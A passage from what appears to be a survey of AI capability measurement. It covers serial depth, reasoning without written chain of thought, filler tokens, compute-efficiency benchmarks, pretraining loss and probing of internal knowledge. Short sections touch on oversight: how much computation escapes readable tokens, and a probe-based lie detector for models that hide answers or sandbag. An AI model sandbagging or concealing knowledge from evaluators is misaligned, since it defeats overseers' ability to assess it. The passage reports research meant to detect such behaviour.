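The term β·Zᵢⱼ accounts for the effects of hardware, server load and settings. The sign before κᵢζⱼ has changed because ζⱼ is now the model's tendency to deliberate, and more deliberation makes T larger. A high ζ could mean that the questions are hard for the model, or that its developer trained it to check all its work twice.

Jo and Wilson did not include this formula in their experiments, and fitting it to delays would be awkward. If each model runs only on its own developer's servers, it can be hard to tell whether a delay comes from a slow server or from the model's tendency to deliberate. Token counts avoid most of this problem, since a busy server does not normally change what the model writes.

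### Four quantities that "speed" can mean

People use "speed" for at least four things: the delay before a complete answer, the number of tokens a system produces per second, the number of tokens it writes per answer, and the number of steps it has to carry out one after another within a forward pass. Ignoring the time needed to read the question, the first three are related by

delay = tokens written ÷ tokens per second

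Two invented systems, A and B, get similar scores on a test.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per answer | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 200 |
| Delay | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Layers in each forward pass | 100 | 50 |
| Layers run in sequence per answer | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Delay on hardware twice as fast | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |

A user would hardly notice the difference in delay between A and B, but B writes five times as many tokens. B's network is half as deep, so it runs only two and a half times as many layers in sequence. Hardware that is twice as fast halves both delays without changing either model.

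The table does not show whether B needs all 10,000 tokens. An evaluator could find out by limiting B to 2,000 and seeing whether its score falls. Token counts are also only roughly comparable between models, because one model's vocabulary may split a word that another's treats as a single token.

Real products can also finish a task sooner without generating tokens any faster. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-5.5* quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's delay per token but used significantly fewer tokens on the same programming tasks. A buyer who compared only tokens per second would have seen no improvement, although the newer model should have finished sooner.

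### What fits into one forward pass

The number of layers matters because of how information moves through a *transformer*, the standard design for language models. At each layer, the processing of a token can draw on what the previous layer computed for that token and earlier ones, so results move up through the layers but never back down. To feed a result from its last layer into its first, the model has to write a token and start another pass.

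With a vocabulary of 200,000, each token a model writes can carry at most about 18 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom. But the model can write thousands of tokens, and each one makes the possible chain of computation longer by another full pass through the network.

The limit applies to steps that have to happen in sequence, and there are often fewer of these than it seems. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one total remains, takes three rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at the same time. The hundred updates in Hou and colleagues' running-total problems would take only seven rounds this way. A large model probably has enough layers for that, so the near-total failure at 100 updates doesn't prove that the networks were too shallow. They may never have learned to do the sum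 in parallel.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gave a precise measure of how much of a network's computation must happen in sequence. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path. The network's *depth* is the smallest such count among all reasonably sized circuits that compute the same function. The size limit excludes Block's table, since a big enough lookup table can replace almost any long calculation with a short one. *Opaque serial depth* is the depth between one point where people can read what the model is doing and the next. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

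Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the longest path, whereas writing one more token allows up to 11,662 more. A thousand tokens of written reasoning would allow at most about 11.7 million.

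Other designs can have far greater depth. In a *recurrent* network, the processing of each token feeds directly into the processing of the next, so the hidden chain grows with the text. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and then revises them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque depth at 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If we judge that people can read the intermediate drafts, the ratio falls to 1.1.

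*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for making that judgement before training starts. Roughly, a point in the computation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human text there, and nobody has since added outputs that did not start out as human text or turned the text into a code for something else. Ordinary later training never changes the result, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness so that a developer can work out the measure from the design alone.

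By their measure, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in openly available models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Depth only sets an upper limit on sequential work, though, and a network may use very little of its depth.

### Tests that forbid written reasoning

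To see how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, researchers make it answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt did this with easy competition mathematics problems while at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He summarised the results as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The evaluation organisation METR had introduced this measure.

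Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in Greenblatt's test, meaning it had a 50% chance of solving, with no written working, a problem that would take a typical competitor 3.5 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model took. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, and Greenblatt considered its estimates roughly reasonable but wanted to replace them with real measurements.

A later and broader study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used 43 benchmarks from different fields. Without chain of thought (CoT), GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. A second measure uses tokens instead of human time. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could handle, without writing out its reasoning, problems that take o3-mini, an older reasoning model, about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a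 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The trend was much the same when the researchers kept only the questions with measured human times, which removes the main worry about Greenblatt's earlier figures.

If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain because the interval is wide.

At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon grows nearly eightfold in three years. Depth has grown much more slowly, if the statement from OpenAI's chief scientist is typical of the industry, so most of the improvement has probably come from fitting more useful work into each pass. This complicates the comparison between A and B. A may write fewer tokens because it needs less computation, or because it does more of that computation between tokens, where a token count doesn't measure it.

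Answering at once is also unfamiliar to a model that has learned to reason in writing, so these scores may understate what its forward pass can do. Researchers can check this by putting *filler tokens*, meaningless text such as a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Redwood Research found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition problems from 45% to 51%, a difference far too large to be chance. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. In earlier work by other researchers, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

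Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps. Because the researcher supplies the text, the model cannot use it to pass a result from its last layer back to its first. But the network processes every filler token, and the final answer can draw on whatever it computes at those positions. The gain from 45% to 51% therefore seems to come from extra parallel computation. Changing how the instructions described the filler made almost no difference, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the unusual prompt makes the model try harder.

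The effect was larger on questions that chain several facts together, such as which river runs through the capital of a given country. Redwood Research reports that filler greatly improved the most capable models' answers to these questions. The extra positions might let a model look up many possible second facts before it has settled on the first, even though chaining facts looks like sequential work.

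### Results per unit of computing

Efficiency can also be a sign of ability. The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model plans machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. Its eight unpublished tasks cover areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model decides which experiments to run, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same limits, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

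They compare a model with the expert at the lower of their two final scores, *s*:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach *s* ÷ model's hours to reach *s*

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores from the same runs doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth did not accelerate.

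An invented example makes the two trends easier to reconcile. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40.

| Model's lead over the expert at every hour | Final score | Hours to reach 1.0 | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 10 | 4 |

When progress slows late in a run, each small gain in score saves a lot of computing. A forecaster who expects experiments to be the bottleneck in AI research should care more about the multiplier, while someone who wants the best result from a fixed budget should care more about the final score.

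Being efficient with one resource may mean using more of another. TasteVal does not count the tokens that the model writes while it plans. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval included zero, and the total cost rose by 53%. The models still cost far less than human experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

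A model may be efficient partly because it can predict how some experiments will turn out and so doesn't need to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. So far, models have closed about half the gap between the error from naively guessing that the next score will equal the last and the smallest error that chance variation would allow.

The models had some bad habits. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, but it still had a multiplier of about 1.7, perhaps because the tasks come with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

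Efficiency on new tasks is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. But his definition also accounts for prior learning, and the compute multiplier does not adjust for how much each model had already learned about machine learning during training.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Regulators have often used the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. The unit is the *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation. According to Epoch AI, this measure was reasonable when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. *Pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, then took 90–99% of the computing, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from data generated by other models, which the rules often don't count.

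Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, that outsiders usually overestimate the company's training compute and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

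Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, a developer in 2025 would need about 1/44 of the computation needed in 2019 for the same result. The ratio could be quite different for the largest models, because Patel and Han used fairly easy benchmarks and at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

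*Pretraining loss* avoids some of these problems, because it measures how well the pretrained model turned out instead of how much it cost. It is the average surprise per token on text the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes loss as a measure that developers could share when agreeing limits on progress. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted those abilities from the numbers. He expects further reductions to bring new ones.

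In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

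| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

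Pachocki concedes that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. He describes later training as eliciting abilities already created by pretraining, while Kaplan describes it as teaching. The boundary between the two is unclear, which is a problem for Harding and Sharadin's account of capability. On Pachocki's description, GPT-4o and o1 may have started with much the same latent abilities, and only the later training brought them out. Whether that training elicited or taught an ability hardly matters to someone judging what o1 might do in the world, because o1 has the ability either way.

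Performance also depends on computing done after training, which neither training compute nor loss includes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and the apparent rate of progress.

### Is speed an ability or a cost?

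A faster chip delivers an answer sooner without improving it, which is a reason to treat time as a resource the user spends, like money. A slower system that gives the same answers only takes more of the user's time.

Some tasks include a deadline. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. They regard speed as partly cognitive because it depends on a system's strategies and on how well it draws on relevant knowledge. They want evaluators to measure speed even though they don't classify it as a faculty.

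With a 45-second deadline, system A would finish its answer, but system B would stop after 9,000 of its 10,000 tokens. On hardware that generated 250 tokens a second, B would finish in 40 seconds and its score would recover. Its performance under the deadline would improve even though the model had not changed. Whether its capability had also improved depends on whether "suitable conditions" include the faster hardware, and an evaluator can settle that only by stating what the claim covers.

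Human response times depend on both the number of mental steps and how fast the brain carries them out, and psychologists have trouble separating the two. Engineers can usually measure both in a machine. The speed of each step depends mostly on hardware, and a company can pay to improve it. The number of steps depends on the model and how it works, so it is better evidence of how the answer was produced.

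The number of steps also limits how much spending more on hardware can speed up an answer. Extra chips can share parallel work, but they cannot start a step until the result it depends on is ready. If the fastest available chip took 10 microseconds to run a layer, A would need at least 2 seconds to run its 200,000 layers, and B would need at least 5 seconds to run its 500,000.

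## Reading knowledge and representations from internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to read what the model knows directly from that activity. Token and layer counts show only how much computation went into an answer. Researchers sometimes describe one model's representations as "richer" than another's, but a model can be rich in one sense and poor in another. The word can mean that the model's activity varies in more independent directions, that a probe can read more information from it, or that the model keeps different concepts more separate.

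### Counting directions

A layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers for each token, but many of them may rise and fall together. To see how many independent directions the activity uses, a researcher runs many inputs through the model and finds the direction in which the activity varies most. The next direction is the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the *participation ratio* is

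PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four variances of 1 give 16/4, or 4. Variances of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same total but give 16/13.72, or about 1.17, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

A higher ratio is not always better. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so adding enough of it to a layer raises the ratio while making the layer less useful. A simple task may need only a few directions. The networks that learned clock arithmetic, for example, solved it with groups of neurons that each used little more than two dimensions.

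The ratio can also change when the network's answers do not. For the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the hidden activity of the balanced network described earlier has variances of 0.5 and 0.5, which give a ratio of 2. The lopsided network has variances of 50 and 0.005, which give a ratio of 1.0002. Yet the two networks compute the same function, and the lopsided one depends on its low-variance direction as much as its high-variance one.

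The participation ratio stays the same when the activity is rotated or scaled equally in all directions, but it can change when some directions are stretched more than others. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a quantity which can change in this way describes one set of weights, not the function the network computes. They accept that the geometry of a trained network is a fact about that network, but a researcher who wants to generalise from it has to show that it is stable across training runs.

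### Reading and separating concepts

A probe's score depends on how the researcher defines the question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when they classified the stone on a square as black or white, but reached 99% when they classified it as "mine" or "yours".

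Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "mine" or "theirs" and "black" or "white", but a probe that only computes a weighted sum can't, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure how well individual neurons separate concepts, using a score based on the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If P is the distribution of a neuron's activity on text about one concept and Q its distribution on text about another, the distance is

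√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon distance between a neuron's activations on two kinds of input is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If we count only whether the neuron fires, a neuron that fires on 90% of sentences about dogs and 10% of sentences about cars has a distance of 0.73, while one that fires on 60% and 40% has a distance of 0.17. A network full of neurons like the second could still distinguish dogs from cars, because a probe that combines many weak signals may separate them almost perfectly.

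### Knowledge that a model does not express

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models know more facts than they express. For each question, they score every correct answer and every plausible wrong one. They define the model's knowledge of the question, K, as the share of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

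Gekhman and colleagues measured *external* knowledge with scores based only on the model's token probabilities: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They measured *internal* knowledge with a linear probe on the model's activity after it has read the question and the answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

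One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and a Gemma model assigned a 76% probability to the answer "BMW". Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
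| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The full study used Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. About 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark them. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could already answer.

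The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so an external K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would be a poor way to elicit such answers. Picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

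### Storing a fact and recalling it

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), needs no access to a model's internal activity to distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which band played its first gig there.

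One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets the fact right in at least one of two tasks that supply the passage leading up to that fact. A model *knows* a fact only if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly. The questions ask about the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each direction.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt could bring out some apparently hidden knowledge.

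The definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), even if the tests were equally difficult. Answers about the same fact are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller. The definitions also don't explain why models did worse on reversed questions but recognised the answers to them just as well in a multiple-choice test, so that result is better evidence of a problem with recall.

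*Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines how reasoning helps models recall facts. Reasoning let models reach correct answers that they practically never reached without it, even over many attempts. The extra tokens helped by allowing more computation, much as filler tokens do, and recalling related facts made the right one easier to find. Inventing facts during reasoning made the final answer less accurate.

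Evaluators also want to detect knowledge that a model withholds on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method shows a model four possible answers and uses its internal activity to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for chance and 0.28 to 0.40 for facts the model did not know. Recognition stayed high when the model hid an answer, so the method could help identify sandbagging on questions of fact.

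### What a probe's success proves

The main objection to probing is that a probe is also a trained model, so it may learn the task from its own training examples or find information that the language model never uses. A linear probe with 4,000 inputs can fit almost any labels on 4,000 examples, including random ones, so its accuracy on training data isn't evidence of what the language model represents.

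Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task* in 2019. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as heads or tails, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 60% on the control, it has probably found information in the network. If it scores 95% on the control instead, it may have learned both tasks by itself.

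Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used a stricter control that compares the probe with what someone could learn without looking inside the model. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

A linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96.4% of the time on logical structures it had not been trained on. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion scored 75.9%, and a separate network that read the text scored 64.2%. The probe still scored 89.7% when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, so it was detecting more than a pattern in the wording.

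The same experiments also gave a negative result on a task where one was likely. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid to the model and asked whether the ant finished at a given position. They chose the incorrect options so that nobody could identify them without following the moves, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 50%. On long paths, the probe of the model's activity reached 58%, which suggests that the model had not worked out where the ant was.

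But most of the knowledge in the logic test could be read from the model's outputs without a probe. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 88.7% of the time, although the model favoured "yes" so strongly that it always gave that answer. Subtracting a constant from the difference raised accuracy to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 98.9% and the score difference 98.0%.

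A constant bias towards one answer cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order. Villuri and colleagues also found a more serious problem. When models wrote their own answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text judged them at least as well as probes did. Some kinds of answer may be more likely to be correct, and a trained probe can learn this, while an untrained score such as the probability of "True" cannot. Tests for hidden knowledge should therefore include a classifier trained on the answers' text among the external scores.

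*LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of this kind rarely check what a model's training data contained. Without that check, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the model stored a fact or inferred it from other facts.

### Changing the activity

Controls don't show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. If one neuron encoded the day of the week but all its outgoing weights were zero, a probe could read the day perfectly even though no answer depended on it. Researchers can test whether the information is used by changing the activity and watching the output. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example in which Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's answers began to turn towards the bridge.

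The *Neuron Persona Library* applies this method to all 442,368 neurons in the main processing blocks of Qwen3-8B, pushing each neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen. Of the 884,736 replies with a push, 34,220 (3.9%) identify the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

The pushes were very strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical size of the layer's whole activity and weakening only if the reply was incoherent. The results show what a neuron can make the model say, which may differ from its role in ordinary use. With strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the same requests were processed in different groups. The clear personas were more reliable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in repeated runs.

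To change a concept, a researcher may need to push the activity in a different direction from the one a probe uses to read it. Yao and colleagues explain why, and the lopsided network gives an extreme case. It represents the input (x, y) as (10x, 0.1y), so a probe needs the weights (0.1, 10) to read x + y. But raising both inputs by 1 moves the hidden activity by (10, 0.1), which is almost at right angles to the probe's weights. Pushing along the weights instead would raise the second output by 100 and the first by 0.01. A failed push may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction, even though the model uses the information.

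### How cleanly neurons hold concepts

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were a poor guide to what a network represents. One neuron in an early image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2022 summary on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls such mixing a "puzzling phenomenon" and introduces small artificial networks for studying its causes.

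The usual explanation was superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. When the neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0, they represent "dog", and when they are 1 and 0.5, they represent "apple". This uses fewer neurons, but "dog" and "heart" together might be mistaken for "apple".

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons responding to more than one feature don't prove superposition. If two neurons represent two features whose directions are diagonal to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

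In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to popularise the standard view. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate *poles*. It estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

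Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in a neuron to growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the cat-and-car neuron seems to respond to pointed shapes, since it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames.

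In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% figure, because it was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now estimates about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Better tools and looser standards could both have contributed to the increase from 1.7% to 70%.

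Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of its examples still look mixed. Under the essay's definition, a neuron that detected ships when positive and tax law when negative would count as having two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one draws the line, especially for weak activity, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

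In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge using a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, activity simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons mix concepts.

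inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the removal test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one of its predictions could therefore take more work, even if every neuron were easy to describe.

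Other researchers have studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the model's running state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model fires on inputs that have little in common but adds the same name, "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

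This explains some of the disagreement, because the same neuron can look mixed when researchers study its inputs and clean when they study its outputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was spread across them but still readable.

Separate tools would still be useful even if neurons were clean. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adjusting neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. In Dingeto's experiments, however, unlearning lowered recognition of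 the targeted facts to the level of facts the model had never known. The two studies may have used different unlearning methods, or the recognition test may miss knowledge that a closer study of neurons can find.

Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, since neurons that are harmless individually could form part of a harmful plan when they fire together. Cammarata's account of how networks use extra room may matter more for measuring representations than the 90%. Among image classifiers, small networks had neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while large networks had neurons for specific cars. Two networks could therefore have equally clean neurons while one draws much finer distinctions.

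### Access, cost and comparison

An outside evaluator usually cannot record the internal activity of a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Calderon and colleagues' tests do not require this access, but they use the model's behaviour to infer which facts it has stored, so they cannot detect a fact that the model never states.

Internal measurements can also require a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled about 5 million answers across three models, and the computation required kept them from trying larger ones. The *Neuron Persona Library* needed nearly 1.9 million replies, including retries, to test one model with one question.

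Comparing different models is harder because a model with 4,000 neurons per layer and one with 8,000 have no shared set of directions. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates the same inputs to one another, using methods such as centered kernel alignment. The result depends on which differences the measure ignores. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that a measure that ignores every reversible transformation cannot distinguish two networks if each layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs and the activity has full rank.

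Even K scores are not directly comparable between models, because the wrong answers in *Inside-Out* came mostly from each model's own attempts. Gemma and Llama therefore ranked different wrong answers, and their gaps of 57% and 14% may partly reflect how convincing those answers were. Giving both models the same answers to rank would remove that difference. Probes for a particular piece of knowledge are also easier to compare across models if they use the same questions and the same number of labelled examples, but a higher score could still mean only that one model stores the information in a form that suits a linear probe.
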